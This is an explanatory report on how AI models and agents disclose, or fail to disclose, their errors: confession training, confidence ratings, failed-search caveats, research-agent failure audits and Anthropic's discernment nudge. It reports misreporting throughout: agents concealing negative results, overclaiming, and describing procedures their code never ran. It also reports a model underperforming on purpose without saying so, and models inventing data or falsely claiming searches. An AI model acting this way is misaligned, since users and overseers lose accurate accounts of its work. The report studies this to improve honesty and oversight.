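Five of the tests measured hallucination, with these average results:

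| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11% | 42.2% |

The model therefore confessed to about 93% of its hallucinated answers, but it also confessed falsely on about 21% of the sound ones. Overall, 78% of its confessions were correct. These rates are approximate because the published figures add up to only 95.3%. If the missing answers were all unconfessed hallucinations, the 93% would fall to 84%.

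The false confessions would matter more in ordinary use, where hallucinations are less common than in tests designed to cause them. Suppose a model hallucinates in 50 of 1,000 answers and confesses at the same rates. It would confess to about 47 of the hallucinations, but also confess falsely on about 196 of the other 950 answers, so only about one confession in five would be correct.

Other models differ widely in how readily they admit to faults. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 40 questions about inventing citations to each of three models that nobody had trained to do so. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on eight of them and two Qwen models on one each. (Ordinary models do sometimes invent citations, so a few of these confessions may have been truer than the scoring allowed.)

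### What the training changed

The ML Safety Newsletter reports that the trained model was much more likely to confess than the default model. But the chart it describes compares admissions in the model's answers with admissions in its confessions, so some of the difference may come just from asking for a confession.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from before and after a newer, somewhat improved round of training. Another model sorted the confessions by how they addressed the bad behaviour each test was designed to detect. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because even before it the model usually said it had behaved well or didn't mention the behaviour.

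When the model had behaved badly, training made its reports more likely to identify a specific instruction it had broken and less likely to express uncertainty about whether the behaviour had happened. In the museum example, the report might change from "the figure may be wrong" to "the figure is a guess, and the user asked for no guesses". The second report is more useful, but it may be more thorough rather than more honest, since a model that expresses uncertainty isn't necessarily hiding anything.

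Results got worse on one test, in which the model had a reason to underperform. In most of the failures that Barak and colleagues inspected, the model's report acknowledged the wrong answers but omitted that the model had given them to avoid the consequences of a high score.

### Errors the model does not recognise

A model can't confess to an error it doesn't recognise. VentureBeat gives the example of a model that has learned a false fact and treats it as true. OpenAI largely accepts this objection. It found that almost all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or unnoticed mistakes, and presents this as reassuring because the model wasn't trying to deceive anyone. But this doesn't much help a reader who wants to know which figures are wrong, since warnings would be most useful for the mistakes the model doesn't notice.

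The third part of the report partly addresses this problem, because a model can report that it guessed the museum's attendance without knowing the true figure. This could help with errors like DeepSeek's three different dates for Kalai's birthday, but not with a misconception that the model repeats every time.

A related objection is that a model's account of its answer may not describe how it produced that answer. Barak and colleagues reply that the same model writes both the answer and the confession, so it can draw on the internal activity behind the answer, including reasoning it never put into words. They suggest that this might give the model greater insight into its own answer, and propose testing whether a model reports more accurately on its own answers than on another model's.

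A guess is a better test of this than the chef's letter. Any model could read the letter and count the words, but "148,000 visitors" looks the same on the page whether the model knew the figure or made it up.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that models can report accurately on themselves. It asked models how they would behave in situations described only in the abstract, then compared their predictions with what they did. The correlation was 0.04. When models were asked about AI assistants in general, their answers matched their own behaviour better, at 0.16, so what little they got right may not have come from self-knowledge. They also understated their harmful behaviour. A confession is an easier task, though, because the model has its answer in front of it and doesn't have to predict anything.

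### A report that repeats the answer's omissions

A model can also leave out a problem it is able to recognise. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (Rocchia, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol and 100 synthetic logs of an AI agent's work. In each log, the agent had sent a query whose results never came back, and the user then asked a question that only those results could answer. The model had to answer and, in the same output, add a structured record with a section for anything unresolved.

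In two runs, 71% and 70% of the records included a statement that nothing remained open. But when Rocchia asked the model directly whether any request had left data missing, it answered yes for every log. An inability to detect the missing data therefore doesn't fully explain the failure to report it.

In the second run, 30 records mentioned the missing results, and so did all 30 of the answers they came with. None of the 70 answers that left out the missing results had a record that mentioned them, so readers could learn nothing from the records that they could not have learned from the answers.

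Adding "Be honest in your response" to the prompt, with no record, worked better. It cut the share of answers that didn't mention the problem from 73% to 9%, although most of the answers that did mention it still relied on the old data and only added a caveat.

Rocchia's experiment isn't a replication of OpenAI's. It used one kind of problem and a model without confession training, and the model wrote the record along with the answer instead of afterwards. Any of these differences could explain why OpenAI's confessions revealed faults that weren't apparent from the answers. Rocchia also developed the record format, but the result was not favorable to it.

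The direct question probably worked because it named the problem. Barak and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about but not to things they didn't think to ask about. A request to "list every figure you guessed" might therefore work better for figures than a general request for uncertainties.

### Asking for confidence as a number

A simpler report is one number, such as "90% confident". Researchers call this verbal confidence, to distinguish it from the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. Verbal confidence is easy to get from a closed chatbot, but two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about its value.

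Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether a model's confidence rating predicts if its answer is right or if the model will commit to it. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence. In a second stage, which it had not been told about, the model saw its answer again and chose either to commit, by showing the answer to a fictitious user, or to say "I don't know".

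Kumaran calculated two AUCs for each measure of confidence, one for separating right answers from wrong ones and one for separating answers the model stood by from those it withdrew. Guessing gives 0.5 in both cases. The difference between the two is

gap = AUC for commitment − AUC for correctness.

The table shows results for four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4, on two sets of multiple-choice questions:

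| Measure of confidence | AUC for correctness | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on a ten-step labelled scale | 0.53 to 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Probability of the chosen answer | 0.62 to 0.80 | 0.02 |

(The median gap for the 0 to 100 ratings leaves out Gemma 4 on one set of questions, where over 98% of its ratings were 100.)

The ratings were sometimes barely better than chance at identifying right answers, but they were clearly better at predicting which answers the model would stand by. The probabilities predicted both about equally well. Kumaran found the same pattern for verbal confidence in four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

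A gap could appear even if the ratings were only estimates of correctness. A model might estimate its chance of being right poorly and then withdraw every answer it rated below some cut-off. Its ratings would then predict its decisions better than they predicted correctness, because it based the decisions on them. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that overlapped with the probabilities. The remainder still predicted commitment but was almost useless for predicting correctness, so what the ratings add to the probabilities is of little help to a reader looking for errors.

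Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 trivia questions and had each model state its confidence along with its answer. The stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude.

The difficulty of the questions may explain much of the difference. The two models in Meyer and colleagues' study got 91% and 92% right, while the four in Kumaran's table got between 29% and 65%. When a model knows nearly all the answers, the few it doesn't know may be easier for it to identify. The studies also used different models and question formats. Meyer and colleagues had only 99 usable questions, of which DeepSeek missed nine and Claude eight, so a few different answers could have changed the AUC considerably.

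Even in this study, the confidence ratings depended on how the researchers asked for them. When they reworded the request but kept the answers fixed, the ratings moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. If a system flagged answers rated below 80%, the wording of its prompt would therefore determine whether it flagged some of them.

Repeating the question did not expose every misconception. The researchers had each model answer three more times, and all three repeats matched the original answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight.

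Meyer and colleagues also had DeepSeek give a confidence level for each of 100 biographical claims. Its confidence averaged 92% for supported claims and 83% for contradicted ones, but only five claims were contradicted, and one of those had a confidence of at least 90%. They recommend using such numbers to decide what to check.

### Who reads the report

A separate report leaves the answer easy to read and avoids the main drawback of hedging, which is that readers reject some right answers. But the user in the museum example would still see the figure of 148,000 visitors with no warning unless somebody passed the report on. When OpenAI published the work, confessions were a research tool and not a ChatGPT feature, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is teaching AI models to 'confess' when they hallucinate*.

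A chatbot could offer the report behind a button, but few people would probably press it, judging by how rarely participants checked links in Ding and colleagues' experiment. It could show the whole report every time, but a list of every instruction could be longer than the answer. A better option might be to show only the failed items, so that the user reads "this figure is a guess" beside the 148,000. The user would then see the caveat, but would also see any false confessions, which have the drawback of hedging correct answers.

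Software could also read the report first. VentureBeat suggests that a company could block an answer or send it to a person for review if the confession reports a broken rule or high uncertainty. At the rates in the hallucination tests, a reviewer for the model that hallucinates in 50 of 1,000 answers would receive about 243 answers, and nearly 200 of those would contain no hallucination. The extra review could be worthwhile for medical advice but probably not for pub quiz questions. eWeek suggests keeping confessions as records for auditors and regulators. These records could reveal a pattern of failures, but too late to help the person who relied on the answer.

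Developers could use confessions to find bad behaviour and train it away, but this might make the confessions less honest. ML Safety Newsletter warns that such training can favour models that hide their faults as well as models with fewer faults. Penalising a model for what it confesses would reconnect the rewards for the answer and the confession, which OpenAI had separated.

In January 2026, Barak and colleagues said they wanted to test confessions at a larger scale. The judge doesn't need to know the right answer, so developers could add confession training to all of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning rather than limiting it to special safety tests. The underlying problem remained in September, when OpenAI disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data (Constantin, 2026, *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*).

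## Reporting failed searches, outdated facts and inferences

An AI agent that searches the web or runs programs leaves a record of its work. Readers or software can check the agent's caveats against that record instead of relying on the model's account. This is useful because, as Rocchia found, a model can leave the same problem out of both its answer and its report on the answer.

### Three caveats and the records they need

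A model that looks something up may need to report a failed search, a possibly outdated fact, or a claim it inferred rather than found, and each of these caveats needs its own record.

| Caveat | Record it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failed search | A log of the searches, with the places searched, the results and any errors | "The council's 2026 price list would not open" |
| Possibly outdated fact | The date the fact applies to, or the model's training cutoff if it answered from memory | "This is the 2023 price" |
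| Inference | The evidence and the step from it to the conclusion | "This assumes a rise of 5% a year" |

(The training cutoff is the date at which a model's training data ends.)

A failed search shows only that the agent did not find something, so the caveat should say where it looked. A short log can support "I found no 2026 fee on two pages of the council's website", but "The council has not published a 2026 fee" would require a much wider search.

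Dates need care because a web page can have several: the date it was published, the date the agent opened it, and the period its figures cover. The period matters most, since a council page updated yesterday may still list the price for 2023.

Caveats can also be false. Obeso and colleagues' model wrote that it couldn't find studies, though it had no way to search for them. An empty search log would have shown that no search took place.

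### An estimated parking fee

In this invented example, a user asks an agent in December 2026 what a resident's parking permit costs in the town of Millbrook. The agent's record has four steps:

1. It searches the council's website for the 2026 fee and finds nothing.
2. It tries to open the council's 2026 price list, but the file won't load.
3. It finds a page that gives the 2023 fee as £80 a year.
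4. It assumes a rise of 5% a year and calculates £80 × 1.05³ = £92.61, which it rounds to £93.

It could then answer in any of these ways:

| Version | Answer | Words |
|---|---|---|
| No caveats | A resident's parking permit in Millbrook costs £93 a year. | 10 |
| Generic disclaimer | A resident's parking permit in Millbrook costs £93 a year. Fees may change, so please check with the council. | 19 |
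| Three specific caveats | I couldn't find the 2026 fee: the council's 2026 price list would not open. The latest figure I found is £80, from 2023. If the fee has risen by 5% a year, which is my assumption, it is now about £93. | 41 |

The first answer presents the agent's estimate as the council's price. The arithmetic is correct, so a checker that only repeated the calculation would pass the answer.

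The generic disclaimer adds almost no information. It would be just as true if the agent had copied £93 from the current price list, so the reader can't tell whether the figure is an estimate or a published price.

The third answer, which has specific caveats, is 31 words longer than the first. The user learns from it that £80 was a real price in 2023, that £93 depends on an assumption, and that they can check the price list. If the true fee is £85, the first answer is wrong, but nothing in the third is false.

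Software could find all three problems by comparing a draft of the first answer with the record. The £93 figure was calculated and appears in no source, the only source is three years old, and the one document that probably contains the answer failed to open.

However, the software shouldn't report every failure. If the agent had later found the 2026 price list somewhere else, the file that wouldn't load would no longer matter to the user. A long run can contain dozens of failed searches, and listing them all would make the important ones hard to find.

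### Flaws that agents found and did not fix

The Millbrook agent had everything it needed to write the three caveats. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) reports that research agents are often in the same position. The study gave 100 research tasks to eight agents, built on models such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Each task came from a published paper. The agents learned what earlier work had established and what problem remained, but not the paper's solution. They then planned a study, searched the literature, ran experiments, wrote a report and reviewed their own work. Thirty tasks had a measurable target, while in the other 70 the agents had no feedback on whether their approach was working. Each agent attempted each task once, for a total of 800 runs averaging 92 steps.

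Experts read complete runs and drew up a list of 45 kinds of failure. An AI judge then examined the code, logs, data and report from every run. It found 12,712 failures, counting each kind at most once per run, or about 16 kinds per run. These were some of the most common:

| Failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Found a critical flaw during self-review but kept the conclusion | 82.5% |
| Overclaimed and concealed negative results | 78.1% |
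| Drew a conclusion that the method did not support | 77.5% |
| Described a procedure that the code did not carry out | 72.1% |
| Left out a critical limitation | 62.2% |
| Made a claim that no run supported | 60.5% |

In one run, an agent tested whether a simple model could predict the energy demand of heating and cooling systems better than a neural network. It reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had barely learned anything. It explained only 7.6% of the variation in demand, and the agent noted that over 60% was typical. In its self-review, the agent called the finding "uninterpretable". It then left the 22.4% figure at the start of the abstract, although a one-line change to the code could have provided a fairer comparison.

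In 660 of the 800 reports (82.5%), the agents recorded a critical flaw in the self-review but did not change the conclusion. They did not hide the flaw, since the self-review was part of the report and anyone who read that far would have found the caveat. People who read only the abstract would have missed it.

The 82.5% is also one of the less certain figures. On 50 runs labelled by experts, the judge had 85% precision and 81% recall across all 45 kinds of failure, but Fei and colleagues don't report its accuracy for each kind. They are less confident about the group that includes this failure, because labelling it takes more judgement than spotting code that contradicts a report.

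### Comparing the report with the run record

The evidence for most of these failures was already in the agent's files. A checker with access to those files could test whether the code contains the procedure in the report, whether the logs support each result, whether each number is credited to the right run, and whether every flaw the agent called critical appears beside the conclusion it affects. Someone with only the finished report could not check much of this.

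Fei and colleagues' validation test supports this. A model that read only the transcript of each run, in a single pass, found 64% of the failures the experts had labelled. The judge with access to all the files found 81%, with higher precision. Some of the improvement may have come from the judge's more thorough procedure, since it also had a detailed checklist and could run code.

Such checks may still be necessary with better models. The number of runs with invented sources or similar evidence ranged from 13 out of 100 for the agent built on GLM-5.2 to 61 for the one built on GPT-5 mini. But unsupported claims, such as results that no run had produced, were about equally common in all eight agents.

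Fei and colleagues suggest that software could block a report's release until the agent has fixed the flawed result or the claim, but they did not test this. A less drastic option would be to move the agent's own warning to the abstract, so that "22.4% lower" appeared next to "the neural network barely trained".

This kind of comparison cannot reveal an explanation the agent never considered, because the record contains no trace of it. A search log helps a little more, since a reader can check it for obvious searches the agent did not run.

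### "Not found" and "does not exist"

An agent can also turn a failed search into a false claim that something doesn't exist. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened when agents answered questions about software. The study compared two ways of searching, using four models and 720 questions on 15 Python projects. In semantic search, the agent retrieves passages of code similar in meaning to its query. In deep agentic search, it sends a second agent to explore the files and return a summary.

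An AI judge failed 1,621 of about 5,760 answers. In 178 of these, the agent claimed that the code in question did not exist:

| | Semantic search | Deep agentic search |
|---|---|---|
| Failed answers | 631 | 990 |
| False claims that code did not exist | 94 | 84 |
| Share of failed answers | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| Share of all answers | 3.3% | 2.9% |

The two methods produced this error in almost the same share of all answers. It made up a much larger share of semantic search's failed answers only because semantic search had fewer failures overall.

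Each semantic search returned only ten passages, so a function that didn't appear in the results could easily have been elsewhere in the project. The agent could accurately have said, "My searches returned no function that does this." An exact search of every file would justify a stronger statement if the agent knew the right name to search for.

In deep agentic search, the agent writing the answer may not know that a search failed. A second agent made 69% of the tool calls, and the writing agent saw only its summary. This hand-off broke down in 414 of the failed answers. In 91% of those cases, the writing agent still gave a fluent, confident answer without mentioning that anything had gone wrong. To prevent this, the second agent would need to report its failed searches along with its findings.

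Agents may also fill gaps with invented material. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) examined about 1,000 research reports and traced over 39% of failures to the writing stage, where agents often produced professional-looking but unsupported content. Another 32% came from problems with retrieving and checking information.

### Evidence from the wrong period

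A chatbot's facts can be too new as well as too old. In *LIFESEARCH*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 agents 203 research tasks from everyday life and work, and graded the reports on 4,014 criteria written by experts. The best agent, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 63.4%. One recurring fault was using current information when the user had asked about an earlier date, even though the agents' instructions described the user's date as "a hard cutoff". Wang and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

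One task asked for a profile of a software project on the website GitHub as of 20 July 2026. DeepSeek-V4 Pro retrieved its figures on 21 August and disclosed this at the start of its report. It listed 103,146 stars (the number of users who had bookmarked the project), about 4% more than the graders' July figure of 99,065. Because the report disclosed the later date, readers could see why its count was too high.

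The report failed the criterion that all information should date from 20 July or earlier. This seems fair, because disclosing that a figure has the wrong date doesn't supply the right figure. But a report that gave the August numbers with no date would also have failed, so training a model on this criterion alone wouldn't reward it for adding the caveat. A second criterion could reward disclosing the mismatch.

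Some LifeSearch tasks ask for caveats. In one, a user comparing tuition fees and admissions figures at two American universities wants the agent to flag any conflicts and gaps. However, Wang and colleagues publish scores by subject area, so the results don't show how well agents handle these requests.

### Stopping at one plausible document

An agent can't disclose a conflict between sources if it stops searching before it notices one. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark from July, tests this with 100 questions that an agent can answer only by combining several records. In one example, the agent must find which supplier had a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The certificates and delivery records show that the answer is Brindle Components. The researchers then add a false trade review that names Orison Fabrication and leave the true records in place.

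| Model | Right without the false document | Right with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

GPT-5.4's average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5 when the false document was present. In one set of runs examined more closely, it always retrieved at least one true record along with the false document. It could therefore have written that its answer came from a single trade review and that it had not checked the delivery records.

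Comparing the answer with the run record would have had mixed success here. GPT-5.4 answered 68 questions correctly without the false document but gave the false answer with it. It had retrieved a complete set of records leading to the right answer in only 10 of those cases. In most of the others, a checker might have been able to say only that the answer was unverified, which would still be a useful caveat.

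When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 all the records directly, along with the false document, it got 91 of 100 questions right. It could usually resolve the conflict once it had the evidence, so its main problem was stopping its search too soon.

### Developers' rules and tests of disclosure

AI companies ask their models for this kind of honesty in general terms. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the October 2026 revision organises the document around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. For the parking fee, this value would cover all three caveats.

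Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the model should acknowledge uncertainty or missing knowledge when relevant, and should be honest about what it did and didn't do.

Rules like these don't guarantee the behaviour. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (凤凰网, 2026). Developers could more easily test a narrower rule, such as one requiring any price from an earlier year to appear with that year. Software could check this by comparing the answer with the dates in the run record.

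Rocchia's test of a prompt is the most direct. A simple instruction to be honest made the model much more likely to mention missing search results, but the test covered only failed searches.

*DRNOISE* also tested prompts, but it measured correct answers, not disclosure. A general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score with the false document from 12 to 28 out of 100. Telling it specifically to distinguish summaries from underlying records raised the score to 67 with one prompt and 64 with another. Both of these prompts warned the model about the problem it was being tested on, so they would probably help less with an unfamiliar one.

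None of these experiments measures how well a prompt or training method produces all three caveats, or how much the caveats add to length or reduce the number of completed tasks. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro sometimes handled doubt by stopping to ask the user a question. Nobody was there to reply, so the run could end with no report. An agent that stated its assumption and carried on would at least have given the user something to check.

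## Prompting users to check the answer

When an agent states its assumptions, users still have to check them. Anthropic's "discernment nudge", from September 2026, is meant to prompt them to do so. It is a skill, a file of written instructions that Claude loads when they fit the task. The instructions tell Claude to end some answers with two or three questions about specific facts, assumptions or missing context.

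### When Claude should add questions

Public Agent Wiki's *discernment-nudge skill (anthropics/skills)* is a copy of Anthropic's file from 10 September 2026, which the site labels as verbatim. In this copy, the clearest cases for a nudge are answers in which Claude has:

- given an estimate or projection that isn't based on the user's own situation
- given advice on a subject such as health, law, money or careers, where the right answer depends on things the user hasn't mentioned
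- stated facts that the user will probably act on or repeat somewhere important
- reasoned through several steps, where a wrong early assumption would change the conclusion
- interpreted data or research for the user
- drafted something for use, such as a plan or an email, that relies on assumptions about the user's situation.

A large share of useful answers would meet at least one of these conditions. If Claude added questions to all of them, people would probably learn to skip them. The file therefore makes silence the default and gives a long list of exceptions:

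| Claude adds no questions when | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|
| It has already done so in this conversation | Repetition becomes nagging |
| The user asked for a simple lookup | The answer is easy to check or not worth the trouble |
| The user will run the code it wrote | Running the code is the check |
| The user only wants to understand a topic | No decision depends on the answer |
| The user asked for creative writing or is just chatting | There is nothing to verify |
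| The user asked for a quick version | The user has opted out |
| The user asked Claude to verify, cite or flag doubts | Claude should do this within the answer |
| The user asked Claude to check the user's own work | The answer is already a check |
| The user supplied the text to summarise or reformat | The user has the source |
| The user asked for Claude's opinion | People weigh opinions rather than fact-check them |

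Claude has to answer in full before adding the nudge. Each question in the nudge should be under about 120 characters, so the questions add at most about 70 words to a whole conversation.

Some of these exceptions have drawbacks. Claude may nudge the user only once, so it does so on the first answer that qualifies, which may not be the most important one. If Claude adds questions to a draft email, it can't add any to a large cost estimate later in the conversation. And a user who asks for "just the headline" hasn't necessarily promised to check it.

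### A bakery's costs and a unit conversion

In this invented example, a bakery owner asks Claude how much it would cost to open a second shop. Claude estimates £85,000, including £30,000 for ovens, and predicts that the shop will break even after 14 months. The answer qualifies because the owner may spend money on the strength of it, and the figures come from typical bakeries rather than this one. It could end like this:

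A chatbot can prompt users to check its answer by suggesting questions about specific figures and assumptions. After an answer about a business plan, for example, it could suggest that the user ask how £30,000 for ovens compares with quotes from their suppliers, what daily sales the 14-month break-even assumes, and whether the £85,000 includes a deposit on the lease, which the user hadn't mentioned.

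The first line is the file's standard wording. The questions are in the owner's voice because the file's instructions are to write questions the user could send straight back to Claude. A general question such as "Can you verify those facts?" would not meet those instructions.

In a separate conversation, the owner asks how many grams are in 12 ounces of flour. Claude answers 340 and adds nothing, because this is a simple lookup.

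Suppose the owner had asked for the same costing but added "flag anything you're unsure about". Claude should then put warnings such as "£30,000 is a guess" next to the figures and leave out the questions. That would arguably be the better answer, because a question about suppliers' quotes suggests that the figure needs checking without revealing that Claude guessed it.

If the owner sends the questions back to Claude, it might reply that the break-even date assumes 200 customers a day, which the owner could recognise as far too many. But it might also defend a wrong figure convincingly, and in the experiments on readers, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers. The question about ovens is safer because the owner would check the suppliers' quotes to answer it.

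### Less checking of documents and code

The nudge prompts users to check facts, question reasoning and notice missing context. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) checked 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026 for 11 user behaviours, including these three. It then compared the 1,209 conversations that produced "artifacts", such as documents, code and interactive tools, with the rest.

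| User behaviour | Difference when Claude produced an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several exchanges | +9.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Noticed missing context | −5.2 |

When users wanted an artifact, they gave more direction but questioned the result less. The drops are proportionally larger than they look because few users showed these habits to begin with. Users noticed missing context about four times as often in conversations where they refined the work as in those where they didn't, a gap that Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* puts at 17.1 percentage points. These figures imply that users noticed it in roughly 21% of conversations without artifacts and 16% of those with them, a drop of about a quarter.

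Conversations with more refinement usually also had more checking. Based on that pattern alone, the extra refinement in artifact conversations should have raised the rate of noticing missing context by nearly two points, but the rate was five points lower.

This correlation doesn't show that polished work makes people less careful, but The Decoder presents it as cause and effect in the headline of an article about the Index. Anthropic suggests that users may treat work as finished because it looks finished, but also offers two other explanations. Artifacts may involve tasks where facts matter less, such as designing a screen layout. Users may also check artifacts outside the conversation, for example by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague.

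The exception for code fits the last explanation. But Anthropic published one combined figure for all artifacts, so the drop could come mainly from code that users later tested. In that case, the Index would give little reason to add questions to documents.

### Evidence that questions lead to checking

Anthropic has tested the skill with "a few enterprises". Its *How people check Claude's work* (September 2026) cites "directional evidence" suggesting that pauses increase discernment, the company's term for judging whether an AI's output is accurate and relevant. "Directional" presumably means that the results pointed towards an increase. Anthropic gives no figures, comparison group or definition of what counted as an increase, and plans further studies to measure the effect.

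Experiments on similar prompts have had mixed results. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts* (Singh, Guan and Rieh, 2025), 40 students researched the effects of AI on education using the search tool Perplexity. A researcher watched half of the students' sessions and sent them questions such as "What perspectives might you be missing from your current understanding?"

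| | With questions | Without questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average topics explored | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| Students who pursued an idea with follow-up queries | 80% | 50% |
| Students who used sources to verify or extend an answer | 75% | 60% |

The difference in topics was clear. The difference in follow-up queries was only just significant, and would not have been if one fewer student in the first group had asked any. The difference in the use of sources, the measure closest to checking an answer, was not significant. A few students found the questions disruptive, and one who was asked to summarise what they had learned asked Perplexity for a summary.

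A larger experiment with automatic prompts gives less reason for optimism. In *MetaCues*, Singh, Taneja and colleagues (2026) had 146 people research either whether to ban social media for under-16s or whether to allow music in exams. Some received a new prompt about every two and a half minutes. One prompt encouraged people to open the linked sources if they had not opened any.

Even so, people with prompts opened about as many sources as people without them (2.8 against 2.6 on social media, and 2.8 against 2.5 on music). They searched more broadly on music, but the difference on social media was not significant. They were also more confident in their final opinions on both topics. This is worrying because people may feel that they have examined an answer carefully when they have done little extra checking. The researchers did not test whether the added confidence was justified.

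Anthropic's questions might work better than MetaCues' fixed messages because they refer to details of the answer. The MetaCues researchers had tried having a language model write the messages, but the results were too inconsistent. Claude may now be better at this, though Anthropic has not published a test of how good its questions are.

Small effects are also hard to measure. *It makes you think* (2025) tested "provocations", which are prompts meant to encourage critical thinking about AI output. Its quantitative measures showed no clear effect, although people who saw the provocations voiced critical thoughts that the others did not. The researchers attribute the lack of a clear effect partly to inadequate measures and too few participants.

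### Users who lack the expertise to check

A reminder helps people who could check an answer but don't think to. Anthropic's interviews suggest that many regular users have a different problem. For *How people check Claude's work*, an AI interviewer built on Claude questioned 129 people who had registered for Anthropic's courses on using AI, and 94 finished the interview. About half (51%) described checking Claude's work against something external, such as a source document, a test, a colleague or another AI.

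Sixty-two people named something that made checking difficult. The most common answer was lack of expertise, though Anthropic had expected it to be time pressure. Some people without technical training couldn't tell whether Claude's code was any good. One person watched gardening videos to learn enough to judge Claude's gardening advice.

Participants rated their confidence at 3.9 out of 5 for knowing when to verify an answer, 3.7 for judging whether it was correct and 3.5 for judging whether it was complete. A nudge that only reminded these people to check would address the skill they already felt most confident in. But the differences are small, and the participants were mostly experienced users who had chosen to take a course, so beginners may need the reminder more.

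Specific questions can help a non-expert to some extent. The bakery owner might not have thought of a lease deposit, but can easily check whether the estimate includes one and compare the price of ovens with a supplier's quote. The questions are much less useful when only an expert could judge the reply. For example, someone who can't read code won't learn much by asking Claude to justify its choice of database.

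Experts can also be swayed by a model's choices. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for a statistical analysis. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. If there were two options each time, analysts who ignored the agent would have matched it about half the time. The decisions had more than one reasonable answer, so agreeing with the agent was not necessarily a mistake, but the analysts' choices evidently depended heavily on the agent's.

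Experts may also have less reason to check, because reviewing and correcting an AI's work can take them longer than doing the task themselves. Kristen Swanson, who led the interview study, calls this a "discernment tax" in The News International's *Anthropic's AI expert spends half her time saying no* (2026).

### Asking Claude to label unsourced claims

The interview report also recommends a prompt that could reduce the expertise a user needs. After Claude has answered, the user asks it to give the source of each factual claim, quote the exact passage, and provide a link or page number. Claude should label anything from its general knowledge "unsourced" so the user knows what to check first.

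In the bakery example, suppose Claude had searched the web before answering. It might reply as follows:

| Claim | Claude's reply |
|---|---|
| A new food business must register with the council 28 days before opening | A quotation from the council's website, with a link |
| Ovens will cost £30,000 | Unsourced |
| The shop will break even after 14 months | Neither label quite fits |

The owner can confirm the first claim by opening the link, without knowing anything about food regulations, and can see that the price of the ovens needs checking. The prompt has no label for an inference like the third claim, which Claude calculated partly from other figures in the answer. The owner would have to ask separately for the calculation and its inputs.

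The prompt would also have been a good test of the claim that poetry boosts memory by 27%. No passage in Illingworth and Jack's paper supports the claim, so Claude could only have labelled it unsourced or offered a false quotation. A user could have caught a false quotation by searching the paper for it.

The labels still depend on Claude applying them correctly. If it answered from memory, it should label every claim as unsourced, but a model that invents references could also invent a passage and a link. Even a genuine quotation may not support the claim beside it. Anthropic does not report how often Claude labels claims correctly.

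Asking for sources afterwards also encourages Claude to look for passages that fit what it has already written. Among the people Anthropic interviewed, 18 described missing one of Claude's errors. Half of them had since changed how they worked, and some now made Claude quote its source before giving any analysis or recommendation. This lets users read the evidence before Claude's conclusion.
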